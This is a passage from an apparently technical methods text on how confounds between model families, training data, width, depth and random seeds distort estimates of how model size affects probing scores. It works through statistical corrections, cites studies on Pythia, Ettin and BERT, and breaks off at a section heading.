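In a hypothetical survey, family A has models with 0.1, 0.3 and 1 billion parameters, and a grammaticality probe scores 70% on each of them. Family B has models with 3, 10 and 30 billion, and the probe scores 85% on each. Across the six models, the score has a correlation of 0.88 with the logarithm of parameter count, with a slope of 7.7 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The usual significance test gives a p-value of 0.02. Yet a tenfold increase in size makes no difference within either family, and family B may score higher because it had better training data.

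The slope comes out this way because it averages the trend inside the families with the trend across them:

pooled slope = w × within-family slope + (1 − w) × between-family slope

Here w is the share of the variation in log size that lies within families. Family B's models are on average 31 times as large as family A's and score 15 points higher, so the between-family slope is 10.05 points per tenfold increase in size. The within-family slope is zero and w is 0.23, so the pooled slope is (1 − 0.23) × 10.05, or 7.7.

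Pooling results from different models can also reverse a correlation. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether the similarity between a model's representations of two languages predicts how well the model transfers a skill, finding names in text, from one language to the other. The correlation was −0.18 across all 396 results from three models, but it was positive within each model, between 0.37 and 0.60. The model with the highest similarity values happened to have the worst scores, and this difference between models outweighed the positive correlation within each one.

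### What else differs between families

The models differ in training data as well as size. Li and Kim's smallest model, Pythia-14M, has about a thousandth of the parameters of their largest, Qwen3-14B. EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens, while Alibaba's Qwen team reports using about 36 trillion for Qwen3, or 120 times as many. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so these two models differ in compute by a factor of about 120,000.

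The content of the training data matters too. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, catalogued 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters and trained regressions to predict their benchmark scores. Adding features of the training data and architecture to parameter and token counts reduced the average prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. The share of code in the training data was one of the most informative features. Models trained on more than about 20 to 25% code tended to do better at programming and worse at language tasks.

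Parameter and token counts still accounted for most of the improvement in prediction. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, guessing the median score for every model was off by 12.3 points on average. Predictions from the two counts were off by 3.9 points, and predictions from all the features by 3.2. But the two counts were used together, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement is due to size alone. Liu and colleagues also warn that developers choose which models to release and that design trends change over time, so their results are associations.

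Release date can stand in for many such changes at once. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. They fitted

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

where C is training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and r is chance accuracy. At equal compute, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same task-related examples, the lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

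They concluded that the newer models' lead came mostly from more training on this type of task. Two other benchmarks support this explanation. Newer models had no significant lead on them in the original format, but had a large lead when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Probing doesn't require the model to answer anything, so training on a question format may matter less, but other improvements in training recipes could still raise a probe's score.

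Giving every model the same fine-tuning before probing is a risky correction, because fine-tuning can change the representations a great deal. Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, probed BERT-base for whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had swapped places. Accuracy at the last layer was 83.2% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model on 364,000 pairs of questions, to judge whether the two questions in a pair meant the same, lowered accuracy by 29.1 points, almost to chance. Accuracy fell by only 5.7 points when the model was fine-tuned on 7,000 of the pairs.

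The number of training steps seems to explain this. When Mehrafarin and colleagues equalised the steps, models fine-tuned on small and large sets scored within 3 points of each other. The task also matters, since fine-tuning on grammatical acceptability judgements raised the probe's score by 6.2 points. All these versions of BERT have the same number of parameters in their layers. Surveys that mix base and instruction-tuned models therefore add a source of variation that may easily correlate with size.

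Model families also differ in their training objective, as the comparison of encoders and decoders showed, and in their tokenizer. One tokenizer may keep "likes" whole, so a single vector represents both the verb and its ending, while another splits off the "s".

### How training data can make a property easier to extract

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, traced one way in which data affect representations. They studied 25 types of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays or which city is a country's capital. For each type, they tested whether a single linear formula could stand in for the model's own computation:

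o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the vector for the subject ("Miles Davis") at a middle layer, and o is the final vector from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They estimated W and b from eight examples by measuring how small changes in s affect o. They then used the formula to edit the subject's vector, for instance to make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They call the share of successful edits "causality". The method trains no probe, but it tests for the kind of linear structure that a linear probe relies on.

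Causality rose with the number of times the subject and object had occurred together in the training data, with a correlation of 0.82 on a logarithmic scale. The edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average count passed a threshold, which was 1,097 occurrences for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B. The threshold held at every stage of training tested, so a relation that is common enough can become linear long before training ends.

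These thresholds can turn a difference in data into an apparent effect of size. If the subject and object of each pair in a relation occur together once per billion tokens on average, a model trained on 300 billion tokens encounters each pair about 300 times, below all three thresholds. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens encounters each about 36,000 times, far above them. If the second model is also larger, a survey would attribute its clearer representation to its parameter count.

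Size may also contribute. OLMo-1B needed 2.2 times as many occurrences as OLMo-7B, which suggests that a sevenfold increase in parameters had about the same effect as doubling the data. Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to determine the role of size. The two OLMo models also come from different releases, and GPT-J had the lowest threshold despite being slightly smaller than OLMo-7B.

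Linear structure also correlates more strongly with frequency than with the accuracy of the model's answers. In OLMo-7B, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with frequency and 0.74 with accuracy. Each star and its constellation had occurred together only about 21 times. The model still named the constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear edits worked in only 44% of cases. More data may therefore raise a linear probe's score even for facts that the smaller model already knows. This effect could be weaker for grammar, since patterns such as subject-verb agreement appear in almost any text.

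### How many observations 25 models provide

Models from the same family share data, code and many design decisions, so a second model from a family adds less evidence than an unrelated model would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random guessing. Agreement was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture.

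Other studies find family resemblance using measures other than errors. *The One-Word Census* (2026) collected one-word answers from 105 models and identified each model's nearest neighbour from the less common answers they shared. The neighbour was a relative for 56 of the 93 models that had relatives in the sample, compared with about 43 expected from how common the answers were. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree from differences in models' behaviour and largely recovered their known history.

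*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses "independent" in a narrower sense. It counts two models as independent if their training started from separate random weights, even when they share an architecture and training data. Two models that share both would be near duplicates in a survey of model size.

Survey statisticians correct for resemblance with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models. If n models fall into groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between members of a group, the effective number of observations is

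n / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used this formula for panels of models that vote on an answer. With an average correlation of 0.391, nine models counted as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models could not raise the total above about 2.6. For 25 models in five families of five, a correlation of 0.8 within each family would leave about 6 effective observations.

That figure applies to an average score. For a slope, the standard correction multiplies ρ by a second correlation, which measures how similar siblings are in log size. In the invented survey, siblings have identical scores and fairly similar sizes (a correlation of 0.80), so the six models count as 2.3 independent models. Li and Kim's families each cover a wide range of sizes, so their size correlation is only about 0.11. Even if ρ were 0.8, their 25 models would count as about 18.

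This more favourable figure assumes that families differ only by a constant number of points. If the effect of size varies between families, the number of families matters more, and Li and Kim have five. Families may not be fully independent either. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different architectures.

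### Comparing models only with their siblings

The most direct remedy is to give each family its own baseline, which statisticians call a fixed effect:

score = a_f + β × log₁₀(parameters) + error

Each family f has a separate constant a_f, while β, the within-family slope, is the same for all. To calculate β, the researcher subtracts the family's average from every log size x and every score y and then combines the families:

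β = Σ (x − family average of x)(y − family average of y) / Σ (x − family average of x)²

In the invented survey, every score equals its family's average, so every term in the top line is zero, and so is β. Anything shared by a whole family, such as its tokenizer or training data, can no longer produce a slope.

Estimating β within families is less precise than pooling the models. In the invented survey, the formula's denominator is 1.0 within families and 4.3 for the six models pooled. If scores typically scattered by 2 points around each family's line, the standard error of β would be 2 points per tenfold increase in size, about twice that of the pooled slope. With six models, we could then hardly rule out a real effect of several points.

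Li and Kim's results hold up fairly well under this check. From the parameter counts they list, w is 0.76, so most of the variation in log size lies within families. If size were unrelated to the scores within families, parameter count could explain at most 1 − w, or 24%, of the variance between models. (The limit would be lower with raw counts.) It explained 51.5% and 59.0%, so differences between families can't account for the whole trend. However, about 70% of the within-family variation in log size comes from Pythia, so a within-family slope would mainly describe Pythia. Two of the other families, OLMo and Llama, combine models from more than one release.

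Pooling model families can hide a size effect as well as create one. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on exam questions in 91 languages. The table gives scores for the five families with more than one size, on questions whose answers don't depend on the region. The last column is the slope within each family.

| Family | Parameters | Accuracy (%) | Points per tenfold increase |
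|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | 49.6, 60.3, 65.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 | 8B, 14B, 32B | 60.1, 62.5, 64.3 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B | 37.5, 56.7 | 20.4 |
| Aya Expanse | 8B, 32B | 39.8, 50.0 | 16.9 |
| Apertus | 8B, 70B | 39.7, 41.4 | 1.8 |

Pooling these 12 models gives a slope of 6.3 points and a correlation with log size of only 0.24, while the within-family slope is 13.0 points. Apertus-70B, one of the two largest models, scores below the smallest Gemma 3 model, which lowers the pooled slope. These scores are for answers, but the same could happen with probes.

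A slope fitted within one model family still includes any effect of the extra inputs that larger models give the probe, and it is weak evidence when the family has few sizes. With three models, a correlation must exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level, and with five it must exceed 0.878. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) found correlations between size and similarity to brain activity of 0.90 over five Gemma 3 models and 0.89 over six Qwen2.5 models. Both are significant, but the second depends heavily on the two largest models, which are far from the other four in size.

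### Letting the size effect vary between families

The slopes in the table range from 1.8 to 20.4, so a single β hides a lot. A mixed-effects regression estimates an average slope together with how much families depart from it:

score = (a + u_f) + (β + v_f) × log₁₀(parameters) + error

The statistical model treats u_f and v_f, the amounts by which a family's baseline and slope differ from the average, as random draws from a normal distribution. This pulls the estimates for families with little data towards the average, so a family with two sizes distorts the result less.

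Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages resemble each other. *Computational Typology* (2025) examined whether the position of a language's affixes correlates with the position of words like "in" or "under". A statistical model with separate components for language families and individual languages fitted the data far better than one that treated all languages as independent.

The method assumes that a family's baseline is unrelated to the size of its models, but in the invented survey all the large models belong to the better family. The regression may therefore attribute part of the family difference to size. Adding each family's average log size as another predictor removes that problem. Having too few families is harder to fix, because five slopes give only a rough idea of how much slopes vary in general.

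### Resampling families and shuffling sizes

A researcher can check how much a result depends on which families are in the sample by repeatedly drawing whole families at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the slope each time. In the invented survey, half of the draws contain the same family twice and give a slope of zero, while the other half contain both families and give a slope of 7.7. The interval runs from 0 to 7.7 because the pooled trend comes entirely from the difference between the two families.

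With five families, about a third of the draws leave out any given one, so about a third of the slopes for Li and Kim's models would be calculated without any Pythia models. Methods that treat groups as the unit of analysis also tend to be overconfident when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups, and notes that with 11 to 20, tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time do so 8 to 12% of the time.

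A permutation test shuffles the sizes among the models and counts how often the shuffled trend is at least as strong as the real one. In the invented survey, 72 of the 720 possible orders give a correlation as strong as 0.88 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.10 instead of 0.02. But this test treats all six models as interchangeable, and they are not, because some belong to the same family. A larger sample with the same family structure could easily give a significant result.

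Shuffling sizes only among models in the same family avoids this. Every shuffle of the invented data then gives a within-family slope of zero, the same as the unshuffled data, so the p-value is 1. But two families of three models allow only 36 arrangements. Even if accuracy rose steadily with size in both families, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.028 for a one-sided test and about 0.056 for a two-sided test. *Character Information in Language Models* combines permutation tests with within-family slopes and resampled families, and a later section covers its results.

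### Scores near the maximum

A slope in percentage points also depends on where a family starts. A probe that already scores 95% on the smallest model can gain at most 5 points. A common correction is to replace accuracy p with its logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

If a tenfold increase in parameters raises the logit of accuracy by 0.8, a model family that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 77%, and one that starts at 95% rises to 97.7%. In percentage points, the first effect looks about six times as large.

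The logit magnifies noise when accuracy is near 100%. On a test of 400 sentences, the difference between four errors and two is 0.7 on the logit scale, almost as much as the whole size effect in this example. The formula also assumes that 100% accuracy is possible. If some labels are wrong, or a decoder isn't given the words it would need, the true maximum is lower and the logit corrects too little.

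### Controlling for compute or loss

Instead of comparing siblings, a researcher can try to hold training itself constant. The partial correlation between size x and score y, controlling for a third variable z such as log compute, is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

where each r is an ordinary correlation between two of the variables. It measures whether size and score still go together once the part of each that z predicts has been removed.

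Compute is a poor choice for z when estimating the effect of size. Suppose that family A in the invented survey had 300 billion training tokens and family B had 36 trillion, and that the data alone caused the 15-point difference in score. The score then rises by 7.2 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Controlling for compute gives a partial correlation of −1 between size and score, and a slope of −7.2 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Greater size appears to lower the score because, at equal compute, a larger model must have been trained on fewer tokens. Controlling for the number of tokens instead correctly gives an effect of zero.

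Larger models usually have lower loss (less error in predicting text) because they are larger. If better prediction and a clearer encoding of grammar develop together, controlling for loss removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure, which statisticians call over-adjustment. If size improves the encoding only by lowering loss, the partial correlation between size and encoding is zero even though size caused the whole improvement.

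Comparing models at equal loss also reintroduces training data as a confound, since a small model that matches a large one's loss has probably had more or better data. Loss per token isn't comparable across tokenizers either, because a tokenizer with longer tokens makes each prediction harder. Controlling for loss does make sense for the narrower question of whether a larger model encodes grammar better than expected from its loss.

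These controls fail within a family like Pythia, where every model is trained on the same number of tokens. Log compute equals log parameter count plus a constant, so the two correlate perfectly and the formula for the partial correlation gives zero divided by zero. Width and depth also rise with model size. No regression on such a family can separate these factors, so researchers have to train models in which they vary independently.

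## Models trained to differ only in size, shape or architecture

If every model in a comparison has learned from the same text in the same order, the training data can't explain why a probe does better on one of them. EleutherAI built the Pythia family this way. Each model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained for 143,000 steps, and at any given step all of them processed the same 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Seq vs Seq* for the newer Ettin suite, using about 2 trillion tokens and including both an encoder and a decoder at every size. The table gives Ettin's settings, and the last column is 2 trillion tokens divided by the parameter count.

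| Ettin size | Depth | Width | Learning rate | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 7 | 256 | 0.003 | 118,000 |
| 32M | 10 | 384 | 0.003 | 63,000 |
| 68M | 19 | 512 | 0.003 | 29,000 |
| 150M | 22 | 768 | 0.0008 | 13,000 |
| 400M | 28 | 1,024 | 0.0005 | 5,000 |
| 1B | 28 | 1,792 | 0.0005 | 2,000 |

Several things still change with size. A probe on the largest model gets seven times as many inputs as one on the smallest, so the artefact from wider inputs remains. The two largest models have the same depth and learning rate, which makes them a good pair for studying width. But even in this pair, the wider model may have learned more, and its probe also gets more inputs.

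The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Larger models usually need a lower rate, so using the same rate for every size would not make the comparison fairer. But if the chosen rate suits the 400M model better than the 150M one, the resulting difference will look like an effect of size.

Training every model on the same number of tokens also gives the larger ones less training relative to their size. Pythia-14M had about 21,000 tokens per parameter and Pythia-12B had 25, while the Chinchilla rule for efficient use of computing power is about 20. Pythia-12B probably would have improved more with further training, which would make the effect of size look smaller than it could be with longer training.

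Comparing models at the last checkpoint also introduces a bias in the other direction, because the small models have got worse by then. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found that Pythia models below 410 million parameters got worse at multiple-choice tests between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and that the smallest models declined most. Earlier work attributes this decline to representations that are too narrow for the model's output step.

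Probing several checkpoints shows how much the number of training tokens per parameter matters. At about step 5,000, Pythia-410M reached 25 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which the 12-billion-parameter model finished training. However, an early checkpoint isn't equivalent to a finished short run, because it hasn't had the gradual reduction in learning rate that normally ends training.

### A higher average can hide losses

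Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) asked in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* whether a larger model does better on every test item or only on average. They trained five sizes of BERT from scratch, from Mini (4 layers, width 256) to Large (24 layers, width 1,024), and made ten copies of each with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the training data. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task. One task was MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, so these results describe behaviour rather than what a probe can read from a frozen model.

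A single Large model did worse than a single Base model (12 layers, width 768) on 4.5% of the MNLI items and better on 7%. But two Base models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed also gave different answers on about 8% of items, although their overall accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. Many of the Large model's apparent losses could therefore be due to random variation in training.

To separate real losses from chance, Zhong and colleagues measured how often the copies of each size got each item right. Large was right less often than Mini by at least 40 percentage points on 4.2% of the MNLI items. They then formed two groups, each with five Mini and five Large models. Because both groups had the same mix of sizes, any gap between them was due to chance. A gap that large in the same direction occurred on 0.35% of items. Subtracting this from 4.2% gives 3.9%, a lower bound on the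 share of items where Large really is worse.

On the same items, average accuracy rose by 10 points from Mini to Large. Across all three tasks, the larger model was worse on at least 1 to 4% of items. Wrong labels explain some of these cases. Among the MNLI items that Mini nearly always got right and Large nearly always got wrong, the researchers judged 66% of the labels clearly correct, compared with 86% for other items.

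Similar losses may not show up in a probe's average accuracy. In the FlashHolmes results for Qwen2.5, scores for some grammatical patterns fell as the models got bigger. Such a drop could be noise or a real decline, and we can't tell which from a survey with one model per size.

### Probing Pythia during training

The PolyPythias suite adds nine training runs for each of the five smallest Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, so there are ten runs per size including the originals. Van der Wal and colleagues probed them for seven properties, including parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, names and sentiment. Their probe is linear, learns how much weight to give each layer, and is trained to minimise description length. They report its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here counts every class equally, and a second measure:

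codelength ratio = description length with the trained model / description length with the same model before training

A low ratio means that training made the property much easier to extract.

F1 rose with model size for both syntactic and semantic properties. The codelength ratio mostly didn't improve with size for syntax, and its final values for parts of speech, dependencies and coreference were similar in small and large models. It improved for semantic properties such as names and sentiment, where it was 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the larger models.

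Width rises from 128 to 1,024 over this range, and the F1 scores include any benefit that the probe gets from the extra inputs. The ratio removes much of that benefit, because the untrained model is just as wide. Part of the F1 gain for syntax may well be an artefact, then, while the gain for semantic properties remains after this correction. However, the two measures differ in other ways, and dividing by the untrained model's value can overcorrect, as subtracting its accuracy can. The suite also has no models larger than 410 million parameters.

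Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters for a different kind of property. Their prompts assign a one-word task to each of six names, add some distracting words and then ask for one name's task. The pairings are new in every prompt, so the model can't have memorised them. A logistic regression tries to identify the right task from the last token's vector at a middle layer. Guessing among the six tasks would be right 16.7% of the time.

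The probe stayed near chance throughout training for the models with 160 and 410 million parameters. For those with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion, its accuracy rose during training and ended between 0.65 and 0.71. Almost all of the size effect therefore occurred between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and the further increase to 6.9 billion added little.

A straight line fits such data poorly. If the two small models score 17% and the three large ones 68%, the fitted line rises about 38 points per tenfold increase in parameters and would predict a score above 100% at 69 billion parameters.

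Width alone is unlikely to explain the jump. It doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, but it doubles again between the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion models with little change in the score. In a second version of the experiment with separate code, the probe's accuracy on Pythia-1.4B rose from 0.261 at the first training checkpoint to 0.972 at the last. The model's width, and therefore the number of inputs to the probe, was the same at every checkpoint, so training must have made the difference.

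The figure of 0.972 also shows how much the score depends on the set-up. The second version chose its layer on separate data, whereas the main one always used a middle layer. At the final layer, the probe on the same model reached only 2.3 times the chance level, or about 0.38. The jump between small and large models is fairly certain, because Pythia-410M showed no clear improvement in the second version either. The plateau among the large models is less certain, because a middle layer might suit one of them better than another. The comparison also uses a single training run for each size.

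The study also includes OLMo-2 models, but their results don't support the same plateau. The probe ended at 2.33 times chance for the 1-billion-parameter model, 1.20 times for the 7-billion and 1.58 times for the 13-billion. With six names to choose from, those would be accuracies of about 0.39, 0.20 and 0.26, so the range of 0.65 to 0.71 can only apply to Pythia. The checkpoints of the 7-billion model cover only its first 34 billion training tokens. Ravulapalli and Chadha also warn that their release lacks the code for the OLMo-2 probes, so nobody can check how the layers were chosen or the prompts built. These results give no reason to think the Pythia pattern holds in other families, though they are too uncertain to show that smaller models do better.

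### Separating width from depth

A researcher who trains models can also change one dimension at a time. Voloshina and Serikov (2024), in *Critical Size Hypothesis*, started from a tiny BERT with a width of 128, 2 layers and 2 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step within a layer). They trained three variants on the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, doubling the width in one, the number of layers in another and the number of heads in the third. The wider model did best on most of their probing tasks. The deeper model did best on two, which tested for the depth of a sentence's syntax tree and the relation between two pieces of a text. They concluded that width matters most for acquiring language.

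The wider model's advantage could come from better learning or from its probe having more inputs, and the study's design can't separate the two. For most tasks, the probe was a logistic regression on the average of a sentence's token vectors, so it had 256 inputs for the wider model and 128 for the others. The study also scored the models on tasks from BLiMP using their own probabilities, without a probe. On these tasks the wider model's advantage disappeared, and on two of them the smallest model beat a full-sized BERT. This is what one would expect if the extra probe inputs had caused the advantage, but the BLiMP tasks also cover different grammatical patterns, which could explain the change.

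The variants also differ in parameter count. By the formula for standard transformers, the starting model has about 0.4 million weights in its layers. Doubling the depth gives 0.8 million, and doubling the width gives 1.6 million, because the count grows with the square of the width. At the original width of 128, a model would need eight layers to match the wider one. Adding attention heads without changing the width adds no weights. The wider model therefore had the most parameters. With one seed per model, we also don't know whether the smaller differences would recur.

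In a second experiment, Voloshina and Serikov looked for the smallest model that could match a standard BERT with a width of 768 and 12 layers. Four of the eight tasks that used a probe required the full width of 768, but only 8 layers. Three others needed a width of only 128, so not every property requires wide input. Probing an untrained copy of each model would have shown, with little compute, how much of the scores came from width alone.

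Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, found a way to vary depth while keeping both the parameter count and the width constant. They changed the inner size of the feed-forward step, which is normally four times the width. The number of weights in one layer is

2 × width × feed-forward size + 4 × width²

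where the last part belongs to the attention step. Take a model with 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and a feed-forward size of 4,096. Halving the number of layers leaves enough weights to raise the feed-forward size to 10,240, while doubling it reduces the size to 1,024. The vectors passed between layers have 1,024 numbers in all three models, so a probe would get the same number of inputs from each.

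They built three such groups, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, and trained every model on about 131 billion tokens. Most of the gain from adding depth came from the first few layers. In the largest group, a model with one layer had about twice the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of the best model. The best depth was 5 layers in the smallest group, 12 in the middle one and 24 in the largest. Adding more layers eventually hurt performance, starting once the feed-forward size fell below the width, since the feed-forward step then has to compress each vector into fewer numbers.

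Petty and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on tasks that test whether they can combine familiar words and structures in new ways. In one task, a model translates sentences into a formal notation and must handle "hedgehog" as an object after seeing it only as a subject. Deeper models generally did better, but on three of the four tasks, extra layers stopped helping somewhere between 2 and 6 layers. Even the deepest models failed when the sentence structure itself was new.

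The deeper models also predicted text better, which might have fully explained their lead. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the deeper models, chosen to match the perplexity of a shallower model at the end of training. The deeper models still generalised better, even though these checkpoints had been trained on fewer tokens. Depth therefore seems to improve generalisation in some way other than by lowering perplexity.

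If the same holds for what a probe can extract, the number of layers matters most when one of the models is very shallow. It would then matter more in comparisons that include the tiny models of Voloshina and Serikov or the smallest Pythia models, which have 6 layers, than in a comparison of BERT-base and BERT-large. This is an inference from fine-tuning results, which don't measure what a probe can extract. Probing the models in these groups would test it directly.

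### Comparing architectures on the same data

Architecture can matter more than the amount of data. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, trained four kinds of neural network on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of news text. They were GPT-2, a transformer; an LSTM, which processes words one at a time; an LSTM with a built-in bias towards nested structure; and a recurrent neural network grammar, which also learned from diagrams of each sentence's structure.

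They tested the models without probes, by measuring how surprising a word is in context. In "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home", readers stumble at "found" because they have taken "kicked" for the main verb. They stumble less when "kicked" is replaced with "forgotten" or "who was kicked". If a model handles the structure correctly, "found" should be less surprising in those versions. The tests combined several such conditions. Across 34 sets of these tests, scores varied much more between architectures than between corpora, even though the largest corpus was 42 times the size of the smallest.

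The grammar network predicted text worse than the plain LSTM on all four corpora, with a perplexity of 70 against 57 on the largest, but it did better on the syntax tests. Matching the models by loss would therefore not have made the two equal in syntax. The grammar network's advantage on those tests isn't purely architectural, because the sentence diagrams gave it information the LSTM lacked.

Parameter count also varied with architecture. On the smallest corpus, the plain LSTM had 13.4 million parameters and GPT-2 had 124.4 million. On the largest corpus, the plain LSTM grew to 88.1 million because more text meant a larger vocabulary, while GPT-2 stayed the same size. The other LSTM had a similar 89.2 million parameters on that corpus, but its hidden vectors had 1,150 numbers instead of 256. The experiment shows that training data alone doesn't determine syntactic performance, but it doesn't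 separate the effect of architecture from the effects of size and width.

Ettin comes much closer to doing so. The encoder and decoder in each pair have the same depth, width, data and learning rate, and differ only in which tokens each token can attend to and in the training task. Weller and colleagues found that the encoders were better at classification and retrieval and the decoders at generating text. On MNLI, the 400M encoder beat the 1B decoder, even after the decoder had further training on the encoder's task. The difference in architecture and training task thus outweighed a 2.5-fold difference in size. The encoders' accuracy on MNLI rose from 79.5% at 17 million parameters to 91.3% at 400 million, but only to 91.8% at 1 billion.

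The training task can also change the effect of size. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) compares masked-word and next-word training at several model sizes. The advantage of masked-word training grew with model size for classifying whole texts and shrank for retrieving them. Next-word training was just as good for labelling individual tokens, and clearly better at 610 million parameters. The effect of size measured in encoders may therefore not apply to decoders, even if both are trained on the same data.

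These are fine-tuning results, and researchers do not yet seem to have probed Ettin. Probing it would help explain the large lead of encoders over decoders that Waldis and colleagues found in models with different training data. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of studies on syntax, gives some reason to doubt that the lead is general. In its regression on 1,577 accuracy scores, decoders scored 0.018 higher than other models (standard error 0.03), controlling for grammatical phenomenon and language. That is compatible with no difference or a modest one in either direction, and the published regression does not control for model size.

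Paired models still differ in how much context they have for each word, so the *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) warns against interpreting a decoder's lower score as weaker sensitivity to context without controlling for the word's position. A probing study of Ettin could control for position by comparing the encoder and decoder separately on words early and late in the sentence. If missing context causes the decoder's lower score, the gap between them should shrink towards the end of the sentence.

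### How much scores differ between training runs

Two models with the same size, data and settings will still differ if their random seeds do, so a difference between sizes has to be larger than this variation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score across runs of one size, and suppose it is about the same at both sizes. With n runs per size, the difference between the two averages has to exceed roughly

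1.96 × σ × √(2 / n)

to be significant at the 5% level. With one run per size, that is 2.8 times σ. With ten, it is 0.9 times σ.

Zhong and colleagues found a σ of 0.2 to 0.3 points for the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT models on MNLI. With one run per size, the accuracies of two sizes would have to differ by about 0.6 to 0.8 points for the difference to be unlikely to come from the seed alone. With ten runs per size, 0.3 points would be enough. The 10-point gain they found from Mini to Large is far larger. For a probe with a σ of 1 point, the thresholds would be 2.8 points with one run and 0.9 with ten. The probe of Mosbach and colleagues scored 0.9 points higher on RoBERTa-base than on BERT-base, which could be due to the seed if σ is above about 0.3.

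The formula treats σ as known, but σ can't be estimated from one run and is hard to estimate from three. The formula also leaves out the error from having a limited number of test sentences. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) developed the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for both. It works like the resampling of model families, but redraws training runs and test items instead. The spread of the resulting averages shows how much the score could vary. For two sizes, the runs must be drawn separately because a small and a large model can't share starting weights. The method treats their seed errors as uncorrelated.

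Sellam and colleagues also released 25 runs of BERT-base that differ only in the random seed. On most benchmarks, Google's original BERT scored within the range of these 25. But it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions, and did worse than them at answering questions about a passage. The new runs used a more recent copy of the training text and slightly different settings, such as more training steps. Small changes like these may be enough to move a score outside the range that different seeds produce. A survey of released models therefore can't use repeated runs to work out how much of a difference between families is due to size.

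Models can also have similar average scores but answer individual questions differently. When van der Wal and colleagues compared Pythia models of the same size trained with different seeds, overall accuracy was generally consistent, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers settled at a kappa of only about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern in BERT. Using a few dozen sentences to show that a larger model has learned a particular grammatical pattern therefore takes more repeated runs than comparing averages over thousands of sentences.

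Two of the ten Pythia-410M runs had spikes in their loss and ended with clearly lower accuracy than the other eight, while none of the 40 runs of smaller models was such an outlier. A researcher with a single 410M run would have a one in five chance of getting a bad one and might conclude that going from 160 to 410 million parameters helps little. The formula above is too optimistic in such cases because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution.

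Repeated training soon requires a lot of compute. One MultiBERTs run took 4.5 days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, for a model with only about 110 million parameters. A family with many model sizes can partly substitute for repeated runs. Each model is a separate run, so the scatter of the scores around a fitted line already includes seed variation, and the standard error of the slope reflects it. Researchers can therefore test for an overall trend without repeating any run, but they cannot tell why one model falls below its neighbours.

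## The size effect for letters, counts and numbers under stricter controls

Few researchers can train a new family of models for every question, so most have to learn more from released ones. Spelling suits this work because the labels contain no errors (the last letter of "cabinet" is always "t"), and a researcher can work out in advance how well a probe could do from crude clues such as the word's length. *Character Information in Language Models* tests the size effect on spelling in 16 models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It separates the spelling information found in a model's vectors for a word in any context from the information that appears only when someone asks for it.

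### Letters stored with the word and letters that appear on request

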